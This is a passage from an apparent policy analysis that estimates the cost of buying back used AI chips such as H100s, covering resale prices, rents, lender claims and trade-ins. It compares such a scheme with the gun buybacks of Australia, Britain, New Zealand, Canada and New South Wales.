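| H100 server module | $22,000–27,000 | $2.73–3.29 |
| B200 | on the used market only since early 2026 | $9.52 |

These are asking prices and brokers' ranges, and Laurent could not access eBay's record of completed sales. Other sources give higher prices. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) put the H100 at $25,000 to $30,000 and the A100 at $10,000 to $15,000 in April, and Hashrate Index, a trade publication, gave a range for the A100 that reached $18,900. Barkr sells valuations to lenders who accept chips as security, and Compute Exchange makes money from the chip trade, so neither is disinterested.

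The payment an owner would need depends almost as much on the chip's form as on its age. A forum commenter told Laurent's readers that A100 server modules sell for as little as $2,500 because most people have no machine to put them in. Barkr finds that complete eight-chip servers sell about four times faster than single cards.

Rents are easier to observe, though they also depend on who is measuring. In mid-October, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual deals, while the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). One cloud company listed it at $2.73 that month (Mills, *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, 2026). By 28 November, the H100 had reached $2.95 (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026).

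Figures for newer chips are less reliable. The same November reading gives $6.88 for the H200, an H100 with more memory, while Mills lists it at $3.62 seven weeks earlier.

### One H100, worked through

Suppose a cloud company has rented out an H100 server module for three years and expects to rent it out for three more. At 70% use, the company sells 6,132 of the 8,760 hours in a year, which brings in about $18,100 at $2.95 an hour. At $2.00 an hour, it would have brought in $12,300.

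The company has to subtract its running costs from that. The chip and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts. If a data centre charges $200 per kilowatt a month for space, cooling and electricity, hosting costs about $3,100 a year.

Repairs cost less than people often suppose. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, repeats the common figure that about 9% of data-centre chips fail each year, which would mean about $2,200 a year in replacements. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, traces the 9% to a Meta paper on training Llama 3. That paper counted interrupted jobs, most of which needed only a restart. At one American supercomputing centre, staff physically replaced 0.82% of H100s a year. That rate rests on only two failed chips, but even at double the rate repairs would cost about $400 a year. The running costs are $5,000, including $200 for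 repairs and a guess of $1,700 for staff, networking and finding customers.

Newer chips will pull the rent down. Suppose it falls 20% a year, and the company wants a 12% return on its money.

| Year | Rent | Running costs | Left over | Worth today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18,100 | $5,000 | $13,100 | $11,700 |
| 2 | $14,500 | $5,000 | $9,500 | $7,600 |
| 3 | $11,600 | $5,000 | $6,600 | $4,700 |

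E is therefore about $24,000, close to the $24,500 middle of the resale range. That is expected when buyers and sellers foresee roughly the same future, although a different guess about rents would have moved E away from the resale price. Giving up the chip would also leave its slot empty for three weeks, losing $1,000 in rent, and take perhaps $1,000 of engineers' time. D is then about $2,000, and E + D is about $26,000. This is more than a sale would bring, so the owner's reservation price for cash is about $26,000.

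The same calculation for an 80 GB A100, with two years left and running costs of $3,000, gives earnings of about $7,700, which is also within the resale range. An A100 runs 8-bit operations at just under a third of an H100's speed, so buying back a unit of computing capacity costs about $26,000 with either chip.

### What moves the price

Each new generation of chips lowers the value of the last. Barkr estimates that a chip loses 30 to 40% of its list price in its first year of service, after which its value holds fairly steady for two to four years. As newer chips arrive, owners move older ones to less demanding work, from training leading models to answering users' queries and then to running overnight batch jobs.

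Shortages raise the amount an owner would have to be paid, and in 2026 they outweighed the factors that lower it. Laurent cites figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that one-year rents for the H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that by April customers had already booked all the new capacity due before August or September. SemiAnalysis also noted that spring that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year, which makes every replacement chip more expensive.

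Open models, which are free to download, add to the demand for old hardware. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* calculates that the cheapest suitable open model costs about a fifth as much per task as a comparable closed one, and argues that older chips can run such models profitably. Ornn sells data on computing prices, but its claim is consistent with the rise in chip rents.

Memory also complicates paying by computing speed. Barkr observes that resale prices follow a chip's memory more closely than its speed, and that an H200 may fetch twice as much as an H100. Yet the two chips do the same number of 8-bit operations a second, so each counts as one H100-equivalent. A scheme that paid $26,000 per H100-equivalent would match the market price of H100s but attract hardly any H200s.

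All this makes a fixed price list risky. In December 2025 a seller on a forum asked $18,000 apiece for three H100 modules still in their boxes. A payment based on that listing would now be about a quarter below the going rate for used modules. Australia could safely base its gun buyback payments on prices from before the announcement because the price of a hunting rifle hardly changes in a year. A chip scheme could also use a date before the announcement to fix its list of eligible chips, but it would have to tie payments to current resale prices, and owners would then wait to hand in their chips whenever they expected prices to rise.

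A shortage of electricity can sharply lower the reservation price. Barkr reports that about half the data centres planned for 2026 have run late because they lacked grid connections or other equipment besides chips, and that new connections in crowded areas take five to seven years. An owner with a fixed supply of power therefore cares about income per kilowatt. One megawatt runs about 770 H100s, which earn $14 million a year at the rents above. It could instead run about 560 B200s, at 1.8 kilowatts each, which would earn $32 million.

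An owner in that position would sell the H100s for whatever loose chips fetch, regardless of their future earnings, because B200s in the same slots could earn more than twice as much. Barkr adds that a chip in a warehouse is worth less than the same chip in a working, powered site. The owner's difficulty is getting B200s to replace the H100s.

In *The Second Contract*, an analysis of cloud companies' accounts, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) argues that owners rarely move a rack once it is installed. It compares renting out the rack with leaving it idle, and any rent above running costs makes renting the better choice. While Blackwell chips are scarce, many owners who are short of power will face the same choice.

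### The quarrel over how fast old chips lose value

The investor Michael Burry, who foresaw the 2008 American housing crash, thinks technology companies are spreading the cost of their chips over too many years. He estimated that they would understate the chips' loss of value by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025). The research firm Alpine Macro replied that this fear was overblown, partly because new software also speeds up old chips.

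*AI Chip Lifespans*, a December 2025 article from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, gives the pessimists' reasoning in more detail. It argues that there are too few buyers of second-hand chips to absorb what Nvidia sells, and that a new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months. Each generation does more work per watt, so at some point the electricity for an old chip costs more than the chip can earn. The article took then-current rents, $2.10 for an H100 and $1.35 for an A100, as a sign that prices had already fallen to running costs plus a small margin. It expected H100s in sites short of power to become uneconomic at any rent once Blackwell chips were plentiful.

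Over the following year the H100's rent rose by 40%. Sternstein (2026) reports in *Charts of the Week*, a newsletter from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that every Nvidia chip in Ornn's data cost more to rent in October than in January. Rents were between 9% and 143% higher than they would have been under a steady six-year decline. He concedes that A100 and H100 rents had been below that trend for longer than they had been above it. His firm invests heavily in AI, but SemiAnalysis and EconoTimes also reported rises during 2026. Rents are still far below their early 2024 peak, which Barkr puts at nearly $8 an hour for an H100.

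The pessimists were wrong about 2026, but old chips could still lose value for the reason they gave. Blackwell chips do far more per watt, and the old ones have kept their value largely because the new ones are in short supply. If supply catches up, the value of old chips could fall quickly. Using last December's $2.10 in the worked example lowers E from $24,000 to about $13,600.

The disagreement over future rents matters for a buyback because owners disagree too. An owner who expects rents to fall 40% a year values the H100's remaining earnings at only $17,400. That owner would do better to sell the chip for $24,500, and would accept the same price from a government, since the disruption costs $2,000 whoever the buyer is. An owner who expects rents to stay level values the earnings at $31,400 and would want about $33,000. A scheme must therefore offer at least the resale price, and how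 much more it must offer depends on the owners who expect rents to hold up. At $26,000, owners who expect steep falls would sell, while those who expect level rents would keep their chips running.

### Chips that belong partly to a lender

Many owners can't hand over their chips even at a price they like, because the chips are collateral for loans. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion against its H100s in 2023, and Lambda and Crusoe followed with similar loans of $500 million and $750 million. McNulty describes a $5 billion loan to Elon Musk's xAI that lets the lenders take over a 200,000-chip cluster near Memphis if xAI defaults, and rent it out until they are repaid. She puts the total debt secured on chips at tens of billions of dollars as of May 2026.

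The sums have grown since. Morales (2026), in *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*, describes a deal in which a separate company buys the chips and SpaceX pays every quarter to use them. The lenders worry that SpaceX might send the chips into orbit, where nobody could repossess them. Retiring those chips would require the agreement of SpaceX, the lenders and the company that owns the chips.

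No public register lists the chips pledged as collateral, but their number can be roughly estimated. If lenders advance about $15,000 per H100-equivalent, every $30 billion of debt is secured by 2 million H100-equivalents, or a tenth of the world's stock. The pledged share must be much higher among smaller cloud companies, because giants like Microsoft and Google can pay for most of their hardware from their own income.

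An owner who has pledged a chip to a lender needs the lender's consent to sell it. Cape Fear Advisors read the loan agreements of CoreWeave and two similar companies, IREN and Nscale, and found that all of them forbid the borrower to sell the servers in the ordinary course of business. A lender would normally want its loan repaid first. If the owner still owes $15,000 on a chip and the government pays $26,000, the owner keeps $11,000. The owner may also owe a penalty for early repayment, which belongs in D.

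Lenders care most about the rent that the chips bring in. An owner who surrendered chips halfway through a customer's contract would also break that contract. The natural time to make an offer is when a contract ends, but even then owners have had no trouble finding new customers. Barkr notes that CoreWeave immediately found new customers for H100s coming off their original contracts.

These ties weaken as the loans are repaid. The loans usually run three to five years, with the largest repayments early, so a five-year-old A100 is probably free of debt, while a new B200 at a small cloud company probably is not. Some agreements also let the lender check remotely that the chips are running, which gives a government looking for hidden clusters less reason to buy those chips.

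### Cash, credit and the chipmaker's share

A trade-in saves money over a cash buyback only when the replacement chip costs the scheme less than it is worth to the owner. The owner accepts less cash because they also get a new chip, but someone has to pay for that chip. If the scheme can get it for C, the trade-in costs C + max(S, E + D) − V in total, compared with max(S, E + D) for a buyback.

A like-for-like swap would not save money over a cash buyback. If a governed version of the H100 cost $24,500, an owner might value it 10% lower, at $22,050, because some customers dislike monitoring. An owner who would accept $26,000 in cash for the old chip would then want the governed chip plus $3,950, and the scheme would spend $28,450.

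In a shortage, a newer chip can be worth more than its list price. At November's rent a B200 brings in $58,000 a year, so a cloud company might value one at $60,000 when the list price is, say, $50,000. If a government could move the company to the front of the queue, the place would be worth $10,000 to the company, and $16,000 would then be enough to get the H100. The buyer who loses that place would bear the loss. An owner who is closing a laboratory and wants no new chip would gain nothing from a place in the queue and would hold out for cash.

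A chipmaker could also sell the replacement below its list price. Suppose a chip sells for $40,000 and costs $12,000 to make. If the owner would not otherwise have bought one, the maker can give a $10,000 credit and still gain $18,000. In 2026 Nvidia has customers waiting, so each discounted chip is one it could have sold at full price. Discounts would make much more sense for the company in a year when sales are slow.

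Nvidia's loan guarantees give it another reason to contribute. In August it announced a $500 billion plan with Blackstone, Apollo, KKR and other financiers to lend against its chips. According to Gulf Times' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026), which carried a Reuters report, the company said it might guarantee no more than 25% of the chips' residual value in some deals. Lenders doubted that the chips would hold their value and asked for a larger guarantee, and sources expected stronger guarantees in the loans being negotiated at the time.

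If Nvidia's guarantee covers a quarter of the price of a $30,000 chip, a collapse in resale prices could cost the company up to $7,500 per chip. A public buyback would support those prices and spare Nvidia the loss, so a government would have good reason to ask Nvidia to help fund it.

Nvidia might still refuse. Its financing plan depends on persuading lenders that its chips are, in a spokesperson's words, "a productive, durable and fungible asset" and can earn money for a decade. Helping to scrap chips after three years would make lenders harder to persuade.

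### The total bill

The table shows two prices multiplied by the chip counts given earlier. The lower price, $26,000, would satisfy an owner who expects rents to fall, and the higher price, $33,000, would satisfy one who expects them to stay level.

| Chips | H100-equivalents | At $26,000 | At $33,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole installed base | 20.2 million | $525 billion | $667 billion |
| Owners outside China whom analysts have not traced by name | 3.36 million | $87 billion | $111 billion |
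| Capacity likely to stay unaccounted for | about 1 million | $26 billion | $33 billion |
| Smuggled into China by the end of 2025 (median estimate) | 660,000 | $17 billion | $22 billion |

The last two rows probably overlap.

Buying the whole stock would cost about as much as Nvidia's entire lending plan, or more than four times what Microsoft spent on buildings and equipment in its 2026 financial year. Cape Fear Advisors puts Microsoft's spending at $115.9 billion. The true cost would be higher, because today's H100 price reflects a market in which nearly all the other chips stay in use. If a government began removing chips by the million, rents would rise, and so would the lowest price each remaining owner would accept. The newest chips also earn more per unit of capacity than the H100.

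Removing a million H100-equivalents would disturb the market much less, because the world's stock is growing by several times that number each year. Buying a cluster of 16 used H100 cards at $18,000 each, plus $2,000 per card for disruption, would cost $320,000, well below the roughly $500,000 that Scher and colleagues gave for new ones.

The $26 billion is a price for chips whose owners could sell them openly and buy others. Holders of smuggled chips in China can't lawfully replace them, so they should value them more than a cloud company in Ohio would. EconoTimes reported in late November that, according to filings in China, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at a Shanghai site with ties to Megaspeed secured a $14 million loan. If the rack was the only security, the lender was counting on each chip being worth about $194,000. A holder who valued the chips at anything like that would not be interested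 in a payment based on world prices.

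## Bans with compensation: Australia's gun buyback and its successors

An owner who values a chip above the price on offer can refuse to sell it unless a law forbids keeping it. No government has passed such a law for AI chips, but several have banned a type of gun and paid people for the ones they already owned. The largest of these buybacks ran in Australia in 1996 and 1997. Researchers have argued about its results ever since, and one Australian state began another buyback in November 2026.

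### How the 1996 scheme worked

On 28 April 1996 a gunman with a semi-automatic rifle killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later, ministers from the federal government and all eight states and territories agreed to ban self-loading rifles, self-loading shotguns and pump-action shotguns. According to the Australian National Audit Office, they had discussed most of the same measures in 1987, 1990 and 1991 without agreeing. The deal also brought in national licensing and registration, storage rules and safety training.

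Officials had about four months to prepare. Most states opened their schemes on 1 October 1996 and closed them a year later. An owner who surrendered a newly banned gun received its market value, based on the national price list described earlier. Dealers could hand in unsold stock at the retail price, which took it off the shelves early, and claim for lost business. An amnesty let people surrender unlicensed guns of other types without penalty, though they received no compensation. Keeping a banned gun became a serious crime, with a maximum sentence of 14 years in New South Wales.

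The federal government paid for the buyback by raising the Medicare levy, an income tax that helps fund public health care, by 0.2 percentage points for one year. It expected to collect about A$500 million. Owners received about A$304 million for some 640,000 guns, or roughly A$475 each. The states received another A$57 million to set up and run the scheme, about A$89 a gun, and the government set aside A$4 million for publicity. Reuter and Mouzos put payments to dealers at A$50 million, which would bring the total to around A$415 million. In a survey by the main shooters' association, about two-thirds of members with an opinion were satisfied with what they got.

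Australia was well suited to a ban. It has no land borders, and its only gun manufacturer sold almost nothing to the public. Some owners bought legal guns to replace the ones they gave up. Imports rose from about 45,000 guns in 1995 to 69,000 in 1996 and 67,000 in 1997. Even if all the additional imports were replacements, they came to about 46,000 guns, or 7% of the number collected.

### Why estimates of coverage run from 40% to 80%

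A scheme's coverage is the share of existing units it collects. Australia knew to within a few per cent how many guns it collected, but could only guess how many guns of the banned types had existed, because some states had never registered guns. State officials' estimates added up to about 1.5 million, which would put coverage at 43%. The highest published estimate of coverage, 80%, implies only about 800,000.

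Estimates of the total number of guns varied even more. A survey suggested 2.5 million after the buyback, a gun-control group estimated 4.25 million, and others claimed as many as 11 million, a figure Reuter and Mouzos could not trace to any source.

Victoria had better records than most. Its register listed 750,000 guns, and the ban covered 220,000 of them. Owners handed in about 210,000 banned guns, but a fifth of those had never been registered. The remaining 168,000 or so were 76% of the banned guns on the register, a share that Reuter and Mouzos give as about 70%. Because the register was incomplete, the true share of banned guns handed in could have been lower.

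The share of banned guns that owners surrendered probably depended on local politics too. Police in Tasmania, where the massacre happened, thought it was 90%. In New South Wales and Queensland, where the gun lobby was stronger, it may have been only half.

The government also surveyed owners by telephone in mid-1997, about three-quarters of the way through the buyback. About 27% of people who had owned a banned gun said they still had one, and most of them said they would probably hand it in. But people may not admit to a stranger that they are breaking the law. In another survey, about 573,000 people claimed to have surrendered a gun in the year to July 1997, although official records showed only about 450,000 banned guns collected. Some of the difference may be guns that the ban didn't cover, and some is probably exaggeration.

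The Attorney-General's Department never set a target, saying the data were too poor. The audit office replied that a properly designed sample survey could have produced a usable estimate. Without one, it said, nobody could easily judge whether the scheme had worked.

### What people handed in

Victoria's records support the title of Reuter and Mouzos's study, "A Massive Buyback of Low-Risk Guns". Nearly half the guns surrendered in the state were rimfire rifles, which fire low-powered ammunition, and almost all the rest were shotguns. Only 204, about one in a thousand, were automatics. No other state published a breakdown.

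The type of gun the government banned mattered more than which individual guns owners surrendered. Between July 1992 and June 1999, people used guns of the banned types in 16% of Australian homicides, or 10% excluding the Port Arthur deaths. The new ban did not cover handguns because they were already tightly controlled. Reuter and Mouzos calculated that even halving homicides with rifles and shotguns would reduce total homicides by only about 5%, which would be hard to detect.

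Ministers, though, mainly wanted to prevent another massacre like Port Arthur rather than reduce ordinary crime, and they banned the kinds of gun that make a massacre easier to commit. Even a rifle that is very unlikely to kill anybody in a given year can be the weapon a mass killer would choose.

A government buying back AI chips would also be trying to prevent a rare event, so a fall in everyday harm would be the wrong measure of success.

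### The dispute over deaths

According to *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?* (Leigh and Neill, 2010), Australia's rate of gun suicide fell 65% between 1995 and 2006, from 2.2 to 0.8 per 100,000 people, and its rate of gun homicide fell 59%. Over the same period, the rate of homicide by other means also fell 59%, and non-gun suicide fell 27%. Gun deaths had been falling for years before the ban, so researchers have to work out how much of the later fall would have happened anyway.

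Reuter and Mouzos (2003) compared trends before and after Australia's reforms and found that homicide continued its slow decline without speeding up. Total suicides didn't fall, although fewer involved guns. With less than five years of data after the ban, they could not rule out a 10% reduction in homicide. They saw some support for an effect in the comparison with New Zealand, which took part in the same ministerial talks but did not adopt the reforms, and where total homicides did not decline. But the share of New Zealand homicides committed with guns fell significantly, which weakens the case for crediting the law with the same change in Australia.

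In *The Australian Firearms Buyback and Its Effect on Gun Deaths*, Lee and Suardi (2008) tested death rates from 1915 to 2004 for sudden breaks at unknown dates, rather than assuming that any change came in 1996 or 1997. This allows for a law that takes effect late or changes behaviour when the government announces it. They found no sign that the reforms had a large effect on gun homicide or gun suicide. However, tests for sudden breaks are poorly suited to finding gradual change, and Lee and Suardi acknowledged that the decline since about 1985 could have hidden an effect.

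The economists Leigh and Neill compared Australia's states and territories, which had nearly the same law but collected very different numbers of guns. Tasmania collected about 6,400 guns per 100,000 people, New South Wales 2,400 and the Australian Capital Territory 1,800. They found that gun deaths fell most where people handed in the most guns, as would be expected if the buyback saved lives. Removing 3,500 guns per 100,000 people, about the national average, cut gun suicides by close to 80%, with no significant change in deaths by other methods. The estimated effect on gun homicide was about as large but much less precise.

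This is the best design of the three, because a national trend, such as better treatment for depression, should affect every state. It still relies on only eight states and territories, some of them very small. The estimate is also implausibly large. It exceeds the entire national fall in gun suicides between 1995 and 2006, which implies that gun suicides would have risen without the buyback, after falling for a decade. The real effect, if there was one, was probably smaller.

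Later studies with more years of data have not settled the question. In 2016 Simon Chapman, Philip Alpers and Michael Jones published an analysis of deaths up to 2013 in the medical journal *JAMA*. Gun deaths fell by about 3% a year before the reforms and about 5% a year afterwards. But suicides and homicides by other means, which had been rising by about 2% a year, began falling by more than 1% a year. Because this change was even larger, the researchers concluded that they could not say whether the gun laws had caused the faster fall in gun deaths.

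*The Effect of the Australian National Firearms Agreement on Suicide and Homicide* (*American Journal of Public Health*, 2018) compared gun deaths with deaths by other means. It reports no additional fall in gun suicide among women after the reforms, and a less favourable trend among men.

The decline in mass shootings is the strongest evidence that the reforms worked. Lee and Suardi and their critics studied ordinary gun deaths, but the ministers had wanted to stop massacres. In a 2006 paper cited by Leigh and Neill, Chapman and colleagues counted 13 mass shootings in the 18 years to 1996 and none in the following decade.

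Anne Morrison Piehl, commenting on Reuter and Mouzos's chapter, warned against reading much into such a gap. Excluding Port Arthur, Australia had suffered a mass shooting in four of the six years before the reforms and in none of the five years after. She assumed a 0.67 chance of one in any year and put the probability of five clear years at 13.5%. But that figure is 0.67 to the fifth power, which is the probability of a mass shooting in every one of the five years. The probability of none is 0.33 to the fifth power, or about 0.4%.

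Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the gap, but there are other possible ones besides the ban. Governments pass laws after unusually bad periods, and quieter periods tend to follow those even without a new law. Shootings may also come in clusters because killers copy one another. The ban did not prevent every massacre. In December 2025 two gunmen killed 15 people at a Jewish celebration on Bondi Beach in Sydney.

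### The cost of each life saved

The best-known estimate of lives saved comes from an earlier paper by the same two economists, *Weak Tests and Strong Conclusions* (Neill and Leigh, 2007). They reanalysed data that other researchers had used to argue that the reforms had little effect. With a longer time series, or with death rates in logarithms, they found statistically significant falls in both gun homicide and gun suicide. Their best estimate was that the buyback saved 128 to 282 lives a year.

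Leigh compared this with the A$500 million raised to pay for it. Economists at the time valued a life saved at about A$2.5 million, so the scheme had to save 200 lives in total to be worth its cost. On his figures, it did so within one or two years. Over ten years it would have saved between 1,280 and 2,820 people, at roughly A$180,000 to A$390,000 each.

The estimate attributes to the buyback the effects of everything that changed in 1996 and 1997, including the licensing, storage and training rules. If Lee and Suardi are right that there was no large effect, the cost per life saved could be far higher. For example, Australia had about 350 homicides a year in the late 1990s. A 10% cut, which Reuter and Mouzos could not rule out, would save 35 lives a year. Over ten years, that comes to about A$1.4 million per life saved, still below the A$2.5 million value.

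The buyback could therefore have been worth the money even if its effect was too small for the studies to detect. A chip scheme would be much harder to assess this way, because there are no annual deaths from hidden AI clusters to count.

### Britain, New Zealand and Canada

Britain knew much more about its guns than Australia did. After a gunman killed 16 children and their teacher in Dunblane, Scotland, in March 1996, the government banned nearly all handguns in two stages. Owners had to surrender larger-calibre handguns by October 1997 and the rest by March 1998. Britain already required a certificate for each legal handgun, and the government used those records to estimate that there were about 200,000.

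Owners handed in 162,353 handguns. Jim Leitzel writes that this was about 25,000 fewer than officials had expected, even though police forces thought nearly every licensed owner had complied. Some people with permission to buy a handgun had never bought one. Others had sold theirs abroad, destroyed it or had it disabled, and clerks had recorded some rifles as handguns. Compensation came to about £90 million, including payments for 700 tons of ammunition, and administration cost another £8 million.

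Handguns were the weapons that British criminals used most, which was not true of rifles in Australia. After the ban, recorded gun crime fell at first, but by 2001 it was almost back to its 1993 peak. The ban targeted the right type of weapon, but it took handguns from certificate holders, and criminals mostly got theirs in other ways. A scheme that bought H100s from licensed cloud companies and missed the smuggled ones would have the same weakness.

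New Zealand did not join Australia's 1996 reforms. It banned most semi-automatic guns within a month of the March 2019 shootings in Christchurch, where a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques. By the end of the year, the police had collected roughly 60,000 of the banned guns and paid owners around NZ$100 million in compensation. The country licensed gun owners but had no register of most guns, and estimates of how many the ban covered varied several-fold. In 2020 the Auditor-General reported that the police had run the scheme well, but that nobody could tell how effective it had been without a reliable count of the banned guns. Administration had cost nearly twice the government's original budget. New Zealand opened a gun register in 2023, but it would have been far more useful before the buyback.

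Canada left a long gap between its ban and its payments. The federal government outlawed about 1,500 models of "assault-style" firearm in May 2020 and promised to compensate owners. In the meantime, owners had to keep their guns locked away under an amnesty that the government extended several times. Payments to gun businesses began only in late 2024 and brought in about 12,000 guns. A 2025 trial for individual owners in Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, collected 25. Alberta and Saskatchewan opposed the programme, which made it harder to find police to collect the guns. Australia had finished its scheme within 17 months of the massacre, while most of the public still strongly supported it.

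A similar delay would be worse for chips. Owners would have several years to sell them abroad or hide them, and chips that the government had promised to buy at market price would lose value each year.

### New South Wales in 2026

After the Bondi attack, New South Wales passed a law that limits how many guns a person can own, rather than banning a type of gun. Hunters can own four and most other licence holders ten, according to an article by Skye Predavec in The Point, published by the Australia Institute, a think tank that supports the law. Owners can sell any surplus guns to the government. The Straits Times' *Australia's New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026) reports that they can receive up to A$1,000 a gun, with the federal and state governments sharing the cost.

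Prime Minister Anthony Albanese intended a national scheme like the one in 1996, but the plan stalled when governments disagreed over who would pay and how it should work. Only New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory have joined. The other states and territories have either set up their own schemes or ruled one out, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026).

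The buyback opened on 2 November at six police stations (The Queenslander, *Buyback bookings*, 2026), before the government had finished the rules on who could keep extra guns. Owners in several country towns, including Tamworth and Armidale, could not hand anything in until January (Crosby, *Gun buyback starts before rules are set*, 2026).

People surrendered 1,949 guns in the first month and applied to surrender another 8,946. Predavec's article says the scheme could remove up to 274,000 guns, almost a quarter of those in the state. The first month's total is 0.7% of that maximum, or 4% with the applications included. It is too early to judge the scheme, because the ownership limits had not taken effect when she wrote in August, and a second phase early in 2027 will pay up to A$10,000 for more valuable guns, which gives their owners a reason to wait.

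The state's police minister, Yasmin Catley, told a radio interviewer that she believed none of the surrendered guns would have been used in crime (Perez 2026, *None of them*). Reuter and Mouzos made the same point about the 1996 guns. Supporters could reply that the aim is to reduce how many guns a future attacker might obtain. But a limit on numbers, unlike a ban on a type, lets owners decide which guns to give up, and a collector with 12 rifles will presumably keep the best ones.

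Scher and colleagues propose a treaty whose 16-chip limit is measured in computing capacity, so an owner could not get round it by swapping 16 old chips for 16 faster ones. New South Wales has no equivalent measure of how dangerous a gun is, beyond its licence categories.

### What the law adds to the payment

Economists have long doubted that voluntary buybacks cut crime. Ferrazares and colleagues found no evidence that American city buybacks reduced gun crime. Leigh and Neill quote three reasons for doubt from the economist Steven Levitt: people hand in the guns least likely to be used in crime, replacements are easy to get, and the schemes are small. They argue that none of these reasons applied to Australia in 1996, because keeping a banned gun was illegal, nobody could lawfully buy another like it, and the scheme removed about a fifth of the country's guns.

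A law that covers only new purchases is much weaker. In 1994 the United States banned certain assault weapons but let owners keep the ones they had. The best estimate Reuter and Mouzos cite is a 6.7% fall in homicides the following year, which was not statistically significant, and one critic thought even that was too high. The Chip Security Act would similarly leave most existing chips alone.

Legal pressure can also work without money. In 1996 and 1997, people in New South Wales surrendered 155,000 banned guns and, without payment, about 37,000 unregistered guns that the ban did not cover. In a second amnesty in 2001, also unpaid, they surrendered only 5,772 guns but registered 72,000 and kept them. Many owners of AI chips would probably also declare their chips for inspection if that made them legal to keep, and the government would save the purchase price.

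More recently, gun sales in New South Wales fell from about 5,000 a month in 2025 to about 2,000 after the December law, according to Predavec. The drop came months before the government offered anyone money. But applications for permits to buy guns jumped in the month of the attack, so some people may have bought early.

For chips, the effect of a ban on the price can be worked out from the owner's choice. Suppose an H100 is worth W to an owner who can keep using it, and the government pays m for surrendering it. If the owner hides it, there is a probability q that inspectors will find it, take it away without payment and impose a fine F. Hiding it is worth (1 − q)W − qF on average. The owner does better to surrender the chip whenever

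q > (W − m)/(W + F)

The earlier worked example put W at about $26,000. The table gives the chance of getting caught that would make surrender the better choice.

| Payment | No fine | Fine of $100,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 21% |
| $13,000 | 50% | 10% |
| $26,000 | 0% | 0% |

Paying half the chip's value halves the detection rate the government needs. A large fine reduces that rate by much more and costs the public almost nothing, if courts impose it. In one Australian study of 284 people convicted mainly of having a gun without a licence, only 11 went to prison, and most were fined, on average A$439. If courts treated chip owners as leniently, the government would need to pay nearly full price or find most of the hidden chips.

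Hiding a chip would also reduce its value, because the owner could not advertise it to customers or use it as security for a loan. That would matter most to cloud companies, which need outside customers, and not at all to an owner who planned to run a secret project.

Leitzel argues that if a ban is good policy, compensating owners may help to get it passed, even if the payments do nothing further to reduce violence. The United States would probably also have to compensate owners, because the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use.

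### The argument over compelling chip owners

Scher and colleagues accept that asking owners to submit their chips voluntarily would be easier politically. They reject it because some owners would refuse, and because the United States and China would suspect each other of holding chips back. Each would then have a reason to hide some of its own, and the agreement could collapse. They therefore think a treaty needs every country to require by law that owners place clusters above the limit in monitored facilities within 120 days.

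A compulsory scheme would be politically very difficult. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to such a treaty. Australia's ministers reached their agreement only after 35 people had died, and even the Bondi attack did not produce another national scheme. Compulsion also gives opponents a reason to organise. Membership of Australia's largest shooting association rose from 42,000 in April 1996 to about 115,000 in 2002, although some joined because membership counted as a legitimate reason to own a gun. Technology companies opposing a chip ban would have far more money and influence than gun clubs.

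Their proposal is meant to limit the cost by letting owners keep their chips under monitoring. A company that had to move a small cluster to an approved building could still use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Owners would lose some privacy and convenience, so the compensation should be much smaller than the purchase price. The government would have to buy chips only from owners who rejected those terms.

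Even a legal requirement would not give rivals the assurance that Scher and colleagues want without a reliable count of the chips. Australia's scheme was compulsory, but 20 years later nobody knew whether it had missed 20% or 60% of the banned guns. Britain had a count, and its total still fell about 13% short, mostly for innocent reasons. Suppose sales records showed 3 million H100-equivalents in a country and its owners declared 13% fewer. The missing 390,000 would be enough for about 24,000 clusters of 16. Some would have broken down, gone abroad or been recorded twice, but a rival could not tell those from chips in a secret project.

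Inspectors could narrow the gap by checking explanations for the missing chips one at a time, so governments should start collecting destruction and resale records long before they need them. The Chip Security Act's optional register would help with this for exported chips.

### Where chips differ from guns

Counting chips should be much easier than counting guns. About 650,000 Australians owned a banned gun in 1996, and many had bought theirs decades earlier from a shop that kept no record. Most AI chips are only a few years old, and a handful of companies designed them. Scher and colleagues would check what owners declare against several years of sales records from chipmakers and server makers, much as in the census proposal described earlier.

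Chip owners are also mostly companies, with accounts, auditors and insurers. One person can hide a rifle without telling anybody, but a company that hides a cluster has to trust its technicians, suppliers and finance staff to stay quiet. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing such people and protecting whistleblowers. A large company caught lying about a few hundred chips also has much more to lose than a farmer caught hiding a rifle.

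A government can ask chip owners for things that would have been impractical with gun owners, such as a signed inventory with serial numbers. Administration would also cost little relative to the payments. Australia spent about 19 cents on administration for every dollar it paid gun owners, but even ten times its administrative cost per gun would be only about 2% of the payment for a $26,000 chip.

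Chips are harder to control than guns in one respect, because owners can easily sell them abroad. Australia is an island and few people elsewhere wanted its old rifles, whereas a used H100 has buyers all over the world. If one country banned ungoverned chips without restricting exports, many owners would sell to foreign buyers who outbid the government, and the chips would keep running somewhere with less oversight. Uneven rules caused a smaller problem of this kind within Australia. Queensland's first law let owners take guns off the register if they no longer worked. Two dealers sold a substantial number of these guns, and people in other states reassembled them into working weapons.

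New supply is also a bigger problem for chips than it was for guns. Before the buyback, Australians imported between 40,000 and 77,000 guns a year, or 1 to 2% of the existing stock. The world's AI computing capacity grew by about a quarter in just part of 2026. If a government made owners sell it their old chips while manufacturers could still sell new ones without governance features, the market would replace the lost capacity within months.

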